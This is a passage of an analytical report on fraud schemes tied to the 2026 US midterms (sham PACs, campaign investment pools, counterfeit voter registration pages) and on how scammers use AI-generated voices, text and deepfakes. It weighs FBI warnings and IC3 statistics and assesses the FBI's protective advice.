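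The buyer of a contract also knows that the whole $500 will be gone if the candidate loses. None of it goes to the campaign, and the buyer doesn't need to recruit anyone. Calling a pool a bet wouldn't make it legal. Betting has frauds and unlicensed operators too, and in December 2025 the FBI issued a separate warning about the risks of illegal gambling.

### No known case

There seems to be no public record of anyone being prosecuted for running a campaign investment pool in 2024, 2025 or 2026, and no news report about an identified victim. A small local case could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, there is much less evidence for this scheme than for registered scam PACs, where court records show who took the money and how they spent it.

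The best evidence that such pools exist is that the FBI has warned about them twice. An FBI leaflet says IC3 bases its public warnings on the information it receives, so the description may well come from at least one complaint, though the FBI has not confirmed this. The FBI listed the pool first among the schemes both times, but that is not evidence of how common it is.

The lack of cases from 2026 is not surprising, because any payouts would have been due only after the election, and victims may still be waiting for them in early December. It is harder to explain why there are no cases from 2024, since members of a pool tied to that year's election have had two years to notice that nobody paid them. Fraud prosecutions often take longer than that, however. Small losses and embarrassment may also have kept some victims quiet, or the scheme may be rare.

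IC3's statistics can't settle the question because its investment fraud category, which includes Ponzi and pyramid schemes, doesn't measure campaign pools specifically. Reported losses in that category were $8.6 billion in 2025, about 41 per cent of all losses reported to IC3 and more than for any other type of crime. The FBI put losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud alone at $7.2 billion and attributed these scams largely to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia. The average investment complaint involved about $118,500. If all 7,280 members of the pool in the example had lost their $500 and reported it, the category's losses would have risen by about 0.04 per cent.

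The cryptocurrency cases suggest what victims of campaign pools should look out for after the election. When victims of those scams try to withdraw their supposed profits, the scammers demand taxes and fees first. Other scammers later offer to recover the lost money. The FBI has not reported either trick in connection with campaign pools, but a member who is asked for a fee before receiving a payout should not pay it.

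### A Ponzi scheme with political friends

On 26 October 2026, eleven days after the FBI's warning, a federal court in Georgia sentenced Edwin Brant Frost IV to 15 years in prison for a Ponzi scheme. The case shows how political loyalty can help sell a bad investment, although the scheme wasn't a campaign investment pool and no investor's return depended on an election.

Frost ran First Liberty Building & Loan in the town of Newnan. He told investors that the company would use their money for bridge loans, which are short-term loans to businesses waiting for longer-term finance. He said they would earn between 8 and 18 per cent, in monthly payments. That is much lower than the 50 per cent in the example, and probably easier to believe.

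The company did make some loans, but most borrowers eventually stopped paying, according to *Edwin Brant Frost IV and First Liberty Building & Loan LLC* (2025) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal investment law. From at least 2021, Frost used new investors' money to pay earlier ones. Fox News quoted the SEC's estimate that, as of that year, about 80 per cent of the interest and principal the company was paying out came from new investors. The company collapsed in June 2025.

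Frost had raised at least $140 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First Liberty president charged with multi-million-dollar Ponzi scheme*. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in May 2026, and the court ordered him to pay more than $76 million in restitution, according to ABC News' *Prominent Georgia Republican gets 15 years in prison* (2026). Losses also exceeded $76 million, an average of roughly $250,000 for each of just over 300 victims. The losses were smaller than the amount raised partly because a Ponzi scheme pays some money back. Members of a campaign pool would probably lose everything they put in.

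Frost presented First Liberty as a politically conservative, Christian lender, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Newnan Businessman Sentenced for over $76 Million Ponzi Scheme* (2026), which draws on the charges and information presented in court. In that announcement, U.S. Attorney Theodore Hertzberg said Frost had used religion, politics and the promise of profits to lure investors. But the department's April announcement of the charge focused on his lies about the loans and the returns. The department has not estimated how many people invested because of his politics.

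Interviews with investors help fill that gap. Richard Hortman, who put in $275,000, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that the company's political connections had reassured him. Judy Stanton and her husband invested $450,000 over time after hearing a conservative radio host vouch for the Frost family. First Liberty advertised on several such programmes, where hosts and guests presented its notes, which had a $25,000 minimum, as part of a "patriot economy". These are only a few investors, and the returns offered must have mattered too.

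Frost also spent over $570,000 of investors' money on political contributions. His investors, who thought they were lending to small businesses, unknowingly helped pay for campaigns. Members of a campaign pool, by contrast, think they are helping a candidate, but the candidate never receives the money.

The IRS, the federal tax agency, has described a case in which investment money also ended up in politics. Two defendants, Li and Wang, charged foreign nationals for access to American politicians and political events. They used the fees for political contributions and falsely named themselves and other US citizens as the donors. Some of the contributions came from people who had invested in the pair's TEC Project, not bet on a candidate. These investors included foreigners who hoped to get US residence permits.

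John Fredericks, one of the radio hosts who had promoted First Liberty, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he had vetted the company in great detail and felt betrayed. He had not invested in it himself. If his account is right, his recommendation was sincere but wrong. The same can happen in a campaign pool, where the person making the offer may be a friend who has already paid in and expects to profit. A scammer without such friends might try an AI-made endorsement. A real friend's invitation may be harder to doubt, even though the friend's sincerity is no evidence that the pool will pay.

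## Counterfeit voter registration pages and the theft of personal data

People who fill in a counterfeit voter registration page give away personal data, and any financial loss comes later, whereas donors to a sham PAC or members of an investment pool lose money at once.

The FBI says the scammers who send the false notice and run the fake state page want the data for identity theft and might target the same people again. A thief with a victim's name, birth date and Social Security number can apply for credit as that person. Even without the Social Security number, a scammer who knows someone's address and phone number can sound convincing in a call about a bank account or tax refund.

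Victims may notice nothing for months, because new voters don't expect an immediate answer from an election office after they send the form. If an unfamiliar loan then appears, they may not connect it with the form, and may report identity theft to IC3 without mentioning an election. IC3 would probably miss many of these victims even if it had a category for election fraud.

### Why registered voters believe it

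Such a message may fool even long-time voters, who can have good reasons to wonder about their registration status. Each state sets its own registration rules and deadline. Georgia's deadline for the midterms was 5 October, according to DeKalb County (2026). North Carolina's was 9 October, but anyone who missed it could still register and vote at an early voting site, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Bulk Voter Registration Mailings Cause Voter Confusion, Additional Work for Counties* (2026). When the FBI issued its warning on 15 October, an offer of last-minute registration was therefore still plausible in North Carolina but not in Georgia. People who have recently moved between states are especially likely to be unsure of the rules.

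States also remove people from the rolls. In some circumstances, a Texas registrar may cancel the registration of a voter who doesn't properly answer an official notice within 30 days, according to the Texas Secretary of State. Three days before early voting began, Contreras (2026) reported in *A new backlog of thousands of voter registration records emerges in Texas* that a state error had left some local offices with a new backlog. A Texan who read that news and then got a text about a registration problem had reason to take the text seriously.

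Some genuine official letters closely resemble the scam. In August 2025 North Carolina began writing to about 82,700 voters whose records lacked a driver's licence number or the last four digits of a Social Security number, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections' *Registration Repair* (2025). In February 2026 it wrote to more than 241,000 voters whose numbers did not match other government records. The later letters did not affect anyone's right to vote, but recipients could easily have feared that they did.

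Rhode Island sent every voter a letter about voter information in November 2025 and began a second stage in February, according to the Rhode Island Department of State's *Voter List Maintenance Mailing*. Secretary of State Gregg Amore said in Ocean State Media's *Why Rhode Island Secretary of State Gregg Amore’s office sent every voter* that voters who found a mistake could correct it on the state's website by entering their licence or state ID number.

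Private groups also write to voters. In June 2026, the Voter Participation Center and the Center for Voter Information were sending about 370,000 mailings to people in North Carolina, according to the North Carolina State Board of Elections (2026). Georgia officials received reports that outside groups had used outdated lists and written to people who were dead or already registered. After a year of such letters, voters may not find another message about a registration problem strange.

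### What a real form asks for

Federal law requires people registering to vote to give their driver's licence number or, if they have no licence, the last four digits of their Social Security number. People with neither say so. Officials then compare the number, name and birth date with motor vehicle or Social Security records (North Carolina State Board of Elections, *State Board Sends Letters to Voters with Unvalidated Identification Numbers*, 2026). A request for a name, birth date and licence number on a counterfeit page is therefore not unusual.

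To check an existing registration, Pennsylvania voters enter only their name, address and birth date, according to *Lehigh County officials warn of voter registration text scam*.

A request for a full Social Security number is more suspicious, because the federal requirement covers only the last four digits, but it isn't conclusive, because a few states ask for the whole number. To tell the difference, voters would have to know their own state's form, which most people fill in only when they move or first register.

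### Warnings from 2026

In April 2026 the Federal Voting Assistance Program's *Phishing Campaign Impersonating FVAP.gov* warned of emails that pretended to come from the programme, which helps members of the armed forces and Americans abroad to vote. The emails had "Newsletter" in their title and contained links meant to collect information or install unauthorised software. The programme did not say what information the senders wanted, how many emails they sent or whether anyone fell for them.

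This campaign fits the FBI's description only loosely. The programme addressed its notice to election officials and told them to report suspicious emails to their IT helpdesk, so the emails' senders may have wanted access to officials' computers more than voters' data. The notice did not mention false claims about registration or a fake state page.

On 24 July the Rhode Island Department of State (2026) warned of an email with the subject line "2026 Vote RI Gov Information Verification", which asked voters to confirm or update their information through a link. The sender's address appeared to end in the state's .gov domain, so even voters who checked it might have trusted the email. The subject was also plausible because state officials had been writing to voters about the accuracy of their records since the previous autumn. On 18 September the department warned of a text asking people to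 confirm their identity for registration records, according to News Radio 920's *RI Department Of State Warns Voters About Suspicious Registration Text* (2026).

In Saline County, Missouri, voters received texts in early March claiming they had moved and must register again. Local radio station KMMO (2026) found that someone had registered the linked website's domain on 27 February through a Canadian firm that hides owners' identities. The site's main page showed the name of Pollus, a polling firm in Washington. A scammer may have borrowed the name, or a real firm may have sent careless texts. County clerk Brittni Burton said the messages seemed to contain outdated voter information, which fits careless outreach slightly better, but the sender is still unclear.

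Later that month, scammers in Louisiana sent texts posing as the Secretary of State's office to steal personal information and possibly charge fees, according to the office's *Statement on Fraudulent Text Message* (2026). The texts were worded like earlier scams about the state's motor vehicle office, and the statement did not link the texts to voter registration.

The closest match to the FBI's description is a text message that Kerr County, Texas, warned about on 4 November 2025, an election day in the state. The message told people they were not registered to vote and asked for their driver's licence and Social Security numbers. County clerk Nadene Alford said her office would never request such information by text.

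These warnings show that suspicious messages were circulating, but none included a named victim or an estimate of losses. There also seems to be no public description of a counterfeit state registration page from 2026. The best evidence of what such a page looks like is six years old.

### The fake Arizona page of 2020

Before the 2020 election, scammers posed as the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that helps states run elections. They sent hundreds of emails claiming that a county clerk could not confirm the recipient's registration. According to Proofpoint's *Agile Threat Actors Pivot from COVID-19 to Voter Registration Themes*, the emails linked to an imitation of ServiceArizona, an Arizona state website, even though they went to people in several states.

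Tom's Guide's *Voter registration scam can steal your personal info* reported that the form asked for a name, mailing address, birth date, Social Security number, email address and driver's licence details. The scammers added a request for a tax number to a later version with the EAC's logo. Proofpoint then found a version that also asked for login details and switched partway through from voter registration to a stimulus theme.

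Proofpoint, an email security company, connected the first Arizona page to other frauds through the email address that received victims' answers. The same address received data from a fake PayPal page and a page offering COVID-19 grants to British businesses. This is good evidence of a profit motive, because someone trying to keep Arizonans from voting would have had little reason to collect data from British business owners.

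In October 2024 the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) reported another email sent in its name, which told recipients to review and confirm their registration application. *Misleading Voter Registration Phishing Email* (EAC, 2024) calls the messages "phishing test emails", which suggests that they may have been part of a security exercise for an organisation's staff. The EAC does not track individual registrations, so it could not know that someone's application was incomplete.

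### Thousands of new election domains

In its *2026 U.S. Midterm Election Threat Outlook* (2026), published in June, the cybersecurity company Check Point counted newly registered website domains as a possible sign of scams being prepared. Check Point's *The 2026 U.S. Midterms Have a Cyber Problem* (2026) reported that about 1,300 domains registered in January contained the word "election" and 2,957 contained "vote". Between 13 April and 14 May, the figures were about 1,140 and 4,010, a fall of 12 per cent for "election" and a rise of 36 per cent for "vote".

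Check Point acknowledged that the number of domain registrations does not by itself establish malicious intent, and Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026) included that caution. TechRadar's headline, *Over 5,000 malicious domains targeting 2026 US Midterm elections spotted going live* (2026), called all of the domains malicious. CyberScoop's *Election threats are focused on campaign systems, not voting machines* combined the January figure for "election" with the spring figure for "vote" and dated both to January.

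Jeremy Fuchs of Check Point told CyberScoop that researchers believed most of the sites would be used for harm. He reasoned that established campaigns have had websites for years, while these appeared quickly and in large numbers. But many first-time and local candidates set up a site in an election year, and "vote" followed by a surname is an obvious domain name. News sites, civic groups and people hoping to resell a catchy name also register such domains.

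Check Point compared the election domains with those from the 2026 tax season, when it flagged one in ten new tax-related domains as malicious or suspicious. That share may be ordinary. Interisle Consulting Group's *Submission of Interisle research report* (2026) found that security providers had already blocklisted 10 per cent of all generic domains, such as those ending in .com, registered in 2025. Check Point did not publish a share for election domains, but as an illustration, if a tenth of the roughly 5,150 election names from the spring were malicious, that would be about 515.

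*Donor beware* (Eppley, 2026) reports that WhoisXML API, a company that tracks domains, found 270 domains tied to political campaigns in Georgia, many of them apparently scams. The apparent scams sold bogus merchandise or collected donations in candidates' names, which places them among the other schemes the FBI describes. A large number of suspicious election domains could therefore include few counterfeit registration pages.

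### Stolen logins for ActBlue and WinRed

Check Point also found about 9,500 leaked logins for ActBlue, the main Democratic fundraising platform, and 6,500 for its Republican counterpart, WinRed. Both were circulating in criminal markets in May 2026. *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (Landers, 2026, PBS News) put the ActBlue figure at about 9,600.

PBS later added an editor's note to clarify where the logins came from, and CyberScoop amended its article to explain how criminals had obtained the passwords. Check Point had found the logins in records from infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords saved in a browser. The programs had infected users' own devices, so the figures are not evidence that anyone broke into ActBlue.

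A criminal could use a stolen login to get into a donor's account or to make a false appeal more convincing. Check Point did not show how many of the passwords still worked or whether anyone had used them. It also did not link them to counterfeit registration pages, and an infostealer can collect passwords without such a page. The gap between the two platforms may reflect how many users each has more than how secure each is.

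Check Point sells services that find copied websites, watch for leaked logins and block phishing emails, and it advertised all three at the end of its post. Its counts may well be accurate, but it has a commercial reason to present them as a serious threat.

### Lawful texts that look like scams

In August 2024, local television stations in Michigan, Arizona and Pennsylvania warned of a text scam. The texts said that, according to the sender's records, the recipient was not registered to vote, and offered a way to register in two minutes. Some recipients knew they were registered, and one was a seventh-grader in Canada. Pennsylvania's Department of State had already alerted counties to a potential smishing campaign, according to Greene County's *DOS Email to Counties* (2024).

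The sender turned out to be Movement Labs, a political consulting firm in San Francisco that was trying to register young people, poorer households and people who had moved. Krebs on Security's *When Get-Out-the-Vote Efforts Look Like Phishing* (2024) gives good reasons for suspicion. The linked websites were less than two months old and gave hardly any information about who ran them. One required visitors to enter their name, address, birth date, email address and mobile number, and its boxes agreeing to further messages were already ticked.

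Movement Labs' founder, Yoni Landau, apologised to registered voters who had received the texts by mistake. He said the firm had tested hundreds of versions and found that these were the most effective at getting people to register. He gave no figures, but if he is right, that helps explain why a scammer would use the same claim. Debra Cleaver, who founded the voter registration group VoteAmerica, said organisers should never tell people their registration status, because voter files are unreliable and often out of date.

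Officials who receive a copy of such a text often can't tell what it is. In September 2024, Maryland's election board called one a scam because the link did not lead to a government website, according to CNS Maryland's *Top election official warns of Maryland voter scams* (2024). Board officials had sensibly not clicked on the link, but by their test the texts from Movement Labs would also have been scams. In California that year, Contra Costa County warned of a potential scam even though the texts seemed to link to the state's real website, according to KQED's *Don’t Trust Texts Saying You’re Not Registered to Vote*.

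Some of the 2026 warnings could be mistaken in the same way, and the Missouri texts are the most likely case. Counting official warnings could therefore overstate the number of scams. A false alarm can also discourage unregistered people from accepting genuine offers of help.

Paper mail has also caused confusion. In July 2026 the Mississippi Secretary of State (2026) warned voters about private mailings with QR codes meant to lead to the state's registration checker, because the office could not confirm that the codes were safe. In North Carolina, a group called Ready to Register mailed an old form listing four parties that the state no longer recognised. Some of its QR codes reportedly filled in the form with another person's information.

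Ready to Register's website runs on VoteSafe, a registration service owned by Elon Musk's super PAC, America PAC, according to Popular Information's *The hidden dangers of Musk's VoteSafe.org* (2026). Since 29 August 2026, VoteSafe's privacy policy has allowed America PAC to share or sell users' personal information. Snopes also examined the data sharing in *How we know Elon Musk's VoteSafe.org shares users' personal information*. The federal government's vote.gov directs people to their state's site without asking who they are.

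In 2024, a similar Democratic-aligned site, vote.pa, was easily confused with Pennsylvania's official vote.pa.gov. It passed registrations on to the state but also used people's data for political messages, according to Broad + Liberty's *Democratic-aligned voter registration website harvests personal data for partisan, political messaging* (2024).

| Site or message | Who was behind it | Personal data requested |
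|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's status check | State | Name, address, birth date |
| Registration under federal law | State | Personal details plus licence number, or last four Social Security digits |
| Site linked in the 2024 texts | Movement Labs | Name, address, birth date, email, mobile number |
| VoteSafe, 2026 | America PAC | Name, address, birth date, email, mobile number |
| Kerr County text, 2025 | Unknown | Licence number, Social Security number |
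| Fake Arizona page, 2020 | Scammers | Name, address, birth date, email, licence details, Social Security number |

The two private groups asked for less sensitive data than a state needs to register someone, while the scammers in 2020 asked for more. The data requested may be a better clue to the sender than the claim about registration, though with so few examples this is only a rough guide.

### When a victim also loses a vote

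The FBI described a fraud for profit. The scammers want data and don't care whether the victim votes. A registered voter who fills in a counterfeit page stays registered. In 2024, one Detroit station warned that the Movement Labs texts could stop registered voters from casting a ballot, but Krebs on Security pointed out that the station did not explain how.

Fake registration pages can do more harm to people who are not already registered, because they may believe they have just registered and learn otherwise only at the polling place. In Georgia, they had until 5 October 2026 to discover the mistake and register, while in North Carolina they could still register during early voting.

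A lawful site can also leave people wrongly believing they have registered. In 2024, some visitors who clicked a button to register on America PAC's website gave the PAC their data and then saw a "Thank You!" page, but never reached a registration form (Fortune, 2024). North Carolina's election board opened an investigation after a complaint. It is a crime in that state to tell voters that you will submit their registration form and then fail to do so, but it was unclear whether the PAC had made such a promise.

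*Here We Go Again* (Charles, 2026), on the conservative site Townhall, reports that voters in Fulton County, Georgia, received false texts about changes to their polling places on election day in 2026. Georgia's secretary of state advised people to check their polling place on the state's website, according to 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026).

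The sender's motive is harder to guess in a case from California. A week before the state's special election in November 2025, voters received texts claiming that they had not returned their ballots. *How to avoid voter scams ahead of the special election* (Garcia, 2025) reported that the texts included the voter's name and address and a link to an official website. The state had not sent them, but a link to a real government site would not have given the sender any data. The texts may have been another clumsy attempt to get people to vote.

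## What AI-generated content added to the schemes

The FBI devoted only two sentences of its October warning to AI. It said scammers use AI to produce realistic voices, images and messages for their impersonations, and that this realism makes the fraud harder to detect.

Both sentences come before the list of schemes. None of the four descriptions or the protective tips mentions AI, so readers can't tell whether a cloned voice is more likely in an appeal from a fake PAC or an offer to join an investment pool. The FBI wrote that scammers "exploit" AI, but that they "could" exploit the midterms. These statements describe a general habit among scammers and do not report that anyone had cloned a candidate's voice during the 2026 campaign.

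Two headlines went further than the FBI's October warning. Markovic wrote that scammers "clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data", which combines separate parts of the FBI's text into a specific crime. Collins (2026) used the headline *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes*, but the October warning gives no numbers and does not use the word "deepfake", which means AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio of real people. Collins may also have been referring to a second FBI alert, published the day after the first.

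### The alert for campaigns and election officials

The FBI and CISA issued that alert on 16 October. They warned election officials, candidates and campaigns that criminals could use AI to write emails and texts that seem to come from an election authority or a campaign, according to EconoTimes. This alert, too, described a possible threat, and EconoTimes mentions no actual case.

The agencies called AI "super intelligence", the term an executive order told federal agencies to use (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The FBI's fraud warning a day earlier still used "artificial intelligence", so anyone searching for official advice on AI scams should try both terms.

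Mchunu (2026), in *Election Officials Flagged as High-Value Targets in New Federal Cyber Alert*, gives a fuller summary, but it is a blogger's paraphrase and weaker evidence than the alert itself. In this account, the agencies said that fake messages now use natural phrasing and everyday expressions that earlier ones often lacked, so bad grammar and spelling were no longer reliable warning signs. They also said that attackers back up false identities with deepfake audio and video, and that smishing through encrypted chat apps had increased over the past year.

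A thief who gets into a campaign's email account can use its real address to ask supporters for donations, and donors who check the sender will find nothing wrong. AI may have helped to fool the employee who gave up the password, even if the message to donors is ordinary.

On 5 December the FBI said that attackers had used AI in campaigns against organisations, including government and law enforcement bodies, since at least October. The statement is stronger than either October alert because it describes attacks that had already happened. But it concerns hacking, and Skinner reports no link to the election. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers.

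Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, asked the FEC in July 2026 to address AI in campaigns, CBS News reported. Without a quorum, the FEC could not have issued a rule even if both remaining commissioners had agreed.

### Where AI could help a scammer

Since the FBI did not connect AI to any particular scheme, the following table is an inference from how each one works.

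| | Sham PAC | Campaign investment pool | Counterfeit registration page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent text | The appeal for money | The offer and later conversations | The false notice |
| Cloned voice | A call that seems to come from the candidate | An endorsement by the candidate or a friend | Little use |
| Fake image or video | An advert or website | An endorsement by the candidate | Little use |
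| Many versions | Appeals for different candidates and parties | A separate conversation with each victim | Notices for different states |

Fluent text has the widest use, and it helps more in longer messages. Max Gannon of the email security company Cofense told Markovic that AI "has erased the clumsy mistakes that once gave these scams away". This is plausible for a long email, or for a scammer with poor English who has to answer questions. Fluency matters less in a text that just says someone isn't registered to vote and gives a link. In 2024, people were suspicious of Movement Labs' lawful texts because of the unfamiliar websites and the false claims about their registration, and better writing would not have fixed either problem.

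Gannon also said that an election gives scammers a lure that takes little creativity, skill or experience to use. If so, many of them could use it without AI.

The organiser of the investment pool probably has the most to gain from AI-written conversation, because he or she has to persuade people that a campaign donation can earn a profit and explain how to those who ask. The FBI said in its annual report that investment scammers often use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once, each of which looks different to the victim.

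Cloned voices suit PAC impersonation best, because a donor may already know how the candidate sounds. Fraudulent robocalls for Liberty Action Group and Progressive Priorities used clips of the candidates in 2016, long before voice cloning was common. Those clips were limited to words the candidates had spoken, but with a cloned voice, a scammer can make a candidate seem to name a committee the candidate has never heard of or ask for a donation that evening.

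A clone of a friend's voice might be more useful in an investment pool, where members recruit people they know. The FBI has evidence of a similar trick in distress scams, where a caller imitates a relative in trouble, and victims reported losing over $5 million to these in 2025. But a pool's organiser may not need to imitate anyone, because members who believe in the pool will invite their friends.

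AI-generated voices and video would add little to a counterfeit voter registration page, because victims expect an official form. The scammers who imitated Arizona's website in 2020 produced one without using a candidate's face.

The scammers sent people in several states to a page for Arizona, a mistake AI could have helped them avoid. A scammer who can easily produce a version for each state no longer has to show Georgians a page for the wrong one. Varying the messages also makes an investigator's work harder, because two victims of the same group may report messages with no wording in common. Investigators can still connect the complaints if the messages share a phone number, website or bank account, which are among the details the FBI asked victims to include.

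AI helps much less with the later stages of these frauds. Scammers still need an account to receive the money, and the operators of a registered scam PAC still have to report their spending to the FEC. Tunstall and Reyes used an outside vendor, shell companies and false names to hide where the money went.

### Imitating members of Congress

The best-documented use of cloned political voices is in a fraud that the October warning did not describe. Since 2023, impostors have posed as members of Congress, Cabinet and White House officials, and senior state officials, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025). They sent AI-generated voice messages and texts to the officials' relatives and acquaintances, then moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. They discussed current events or proposed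 a meeting with someone important before asking for copies of personal documents or a wire transfer.

The impostors wanted money and personal data, like the scammers in the October warning, but they had different targets. In its alert of 19 December 2025, the FBI (2025) told victims to contact their "relevant security officials" as well as IC3, which is advice for people in or close to government. An impostor may find it worthwhile to spend time on a senator's friend, who may have valuable information or a lot of money. Spending that time on a voter who might give $25 makes less sense, unless the scammer can automate most of the work.

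The alert shows that criminals have used AI to imitate politicians, but it is weak evidence that they did so to collect small campaign donations.

### Deepfakes in political adverts

Voters have seen deepfakes of politicians in scam adverts on Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram, according to *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, published in October 2025 by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. The group used Meta's public advert library to look up the advertisers that had spent the most on political and social issues in four periods ending on 1 July 2025, the longest of them 90 days.

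The researchers classed an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of five criteria: it offered government benefits that fact-checkers had found to be fake, it used sales tactics that the Federal Trade Commission lists as signs of a scam, several people had complained that it cheated them, it resembled a scam network that the project had already exposed, and Meta had removed adverts it ran for deceptive practices. They found 63 such advertisers, which had run over 150,600 political adverts and spent $49 million on them over the lifetime of their accounts.

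One of these advertisers, Relief Eligibility Center, changed President Trump's words in footage of a White House Rose Garden speech so that he seemed to promise $5,000 to every American. It paid between $2,500 and $3,000 to show the advert to people over 65 in more than 20 states. The advert reached an estimated audience of over a million, at about 0.3 cents or less per person. Other advertisers used deepfakes of Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, to promote similar payments.

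Meta requires political advertisers to disclose digitally altered footage of real people, but the researchers saw no such notice on the Relief Eligibility Center adverts. Meta had removed adverts from all 63 advertisers in the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising at the end of September. Meta disabled 35 accounts. Six accounts had each spent over $1 million before being disabled or deleted. Meta told The New York Times that it enforced its rules vigorously and would invest in new technical defences.

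The $49 million total includes spending on adverts with ordinary photographs and voiceovers, though the study's title could suggest that scammers spent it all on deepfakes. None of the five criteria concerns AI, and the researchers did not say how many of the 150,600 adverts contained a deepfake.

Some of the biggest spenders in the study seem to have done well without AI-generated content. End The Wokeness offered supporters of the president a "free" hat, and customers then complained of unexpected subscription charges. It spent over $2.3 million in 90 days, more than 16 times as much as Relief Eligibility Center. Senior Health Daily USA spent $705,366 in the same period on adverts with an image of Trump and a voiceover about a spending card. These amounts are what the advertisers paid Meta, and nobody knows how much they took from victims. "Scam" is the project's own classification.

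The adverts also differ from the schemes in the October warning. The deepfakes offered people government money, whereas a sham PAC asks them to give money to a cause. The most similar scheme is the counterfeit registration page, which also promises something official to get people to a website. Hannah Grace, one of the advertisers that didn't use deepfakes, sent people to a form that asked for their name and email address. None of the adverts the project described in detail asked for a campaign donation or offered a return on one.

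Still, the study shows that more than a year before the midterms, criminals had convincing enough footage of politicians and a cheap way to distribute it. They could easily adapt such an advert to promote a campaign investment pool. Dingell and Pfluger (2025), two members of the House, cited the study in a letter to Meta that month and complained that the company had let repeat offenders keep advertising. Their letter relied on the study and press coverage of it, so it added political pressure but little new evidence.

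### How many victims mention AI

IC3's annual report on 2025 was the first to give a figure for losses to scams involving AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). IC3 marked 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of about $893 million. These made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses.

The average AI-related complaint involved about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, in which people lose large sums with or without AI, made up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can steal.

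The FBI defines a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. Nobody has to establish that the scammer used AI. The label would therefore apply to a complaint about a fake company that claimed to trade shares with AI, even if people wrote all its messages. It would also apply to a complaint from someone who mistook a human impersonator for a voice clone.

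Victims probably miss AI more often than they report it by mistake. Fluent text gives almost no sign of how it was written, so people who filled in a counterfeit registration page might remember an official-looking email but have no way of knowing whether AI wrote it. Victims are also likely to recognize a poor voice clone more often than a good one, so the number of complaints that mention AI could even fall as the technology improves.

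SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true figure may well be higher, but $893 million isn't a strict minimum, because some of the complaints may not involve AI. The FBI made a weaker argument in the report. It compared the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of over $8 billion, and said the gap demonstrated that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. A gap of that size would also appear if most investment scammers had not used AI.

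The figures for individual crime types show how rarely victims of the frauds closest to the election schemes mentioned AI.

| IC3 crime type | Closest election scheme | Complaints in 2025 | Mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Campaign investment pool | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Charity | Sham PAC, loosely | 662 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Identity theft | Counterfeit registration page | 31,675 | 460 | 1.5% |
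| Non-payment and non-delivery | Campaign merchandise | 56,478 | 609 | 1.1% |
| Phishing and spoofing | Counterfeit registration page | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% |

These shares may be too low, because the breakdown by crime type covers only about 13,500 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints. The FBI did not account for the other nearly 8,900. Even if all of them were about phishing, only about 5 per cent of phishing complaints would have mentioned AI.

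FEDagent reported that scammers posing as government officials used AI-generated voice messages as well as calls and texts, yet only 260 of the 32,424 complaints in the breakdown, or 0.8 per cent, referred to AI. Either these messages were a small part of the fraud or most people who heard them did not recognise them as synthetic.

People aged 60 or over mentioned AI in 1.6 per cent of their complaints, less often than complainants as a whole, but they reported 39 per cent of the AI-related losses. The lower rate may mean that older people encounter AI scams less often or that they are less likely to recognise them, but the complaints can't show which.

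The 2025 figures cannot show whether AI use is growing, because IC3 did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024.

### Schemes that worked without AI

Two views of AI's role fit this evidence. The first, which the FBI and Gannon share, is that AI has removed the mistakes that used to alert people to scams and has made each attempt cheaper. On this view, scammers can approach more people, including some who were once too small or too difficult a target, and a larger share will believe the message.

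AI can also be seen as an addition to schemes that already worked. The FBI described the same four schemes in 2024 without mentioning AI. The sham PAC operators in the court cases raised their money through recorded calls, telephone salespeople, emails and online adverts, mostly before 2020. Often they didn't impersonate a candidate. Zeitlin's callers, for example, lied about what a PAC did with its money, which didn't require a fake voice. The FBI noted in its annual report that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, and attributed the change to how widely available the technology has become.

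The older cases show that scammers can succeed without AI, but not how much more Tunstall would have raised with it. The FBI's silence about AI in October 2024 is also weak evidence, since it issued a separate warning on generative AI weeks later. Complaints don't help much either, because they come from people who lost money or noticed something wrong, not from those who ignored the same message. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to send similar people AI-made and ordinary versions of the same appeal and compare the responses. The FBI cited no such comparison for its claim that realism makes victims more likely to lose money.

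AI probably helps some of these schemes more than others. It matters least to a registered scam PAC, which doesn't need to fake its registration and can hire people to make its calls. It may matter more to someone who impersonates a PAC or sends false notices about voter registration, because these frauds depend on reaching many people with a message that looks genuine at a glance. The campaign investment pool could change most. Its promise is so implausible that a scammer needs either a trusted friend or a long conversation to sell it, and AI can now impersonate the friend or carry on the conversation. There is still no public case of anyone using AI to sell such a pool.

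## How well the FBI's protective steps work

The FBI's main advice in the October warning is to verify a request through a separate channel, which works as well against a convincing AI-made fake as against a clumsy one. But most of the FBI's tips help with only some of the schemes.

| Advice | PAC impersonation | Registered scam PAC | Campaign investment pool | Counterfeit registration page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
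| Distrust unsolicited contact | Helps | Helps | Helps, unless a friend makes the offer | Helps |
| Treat no donation as an investment | No effect | No effect | Blocks it | No effect |
| Check the committee at the FEC | May wrongly reassure | Helps | Little use | No effect |
| Confirm contact details independently | Blocks it | No effect | Helps if the organiser claims to be from a campaign | Helps |
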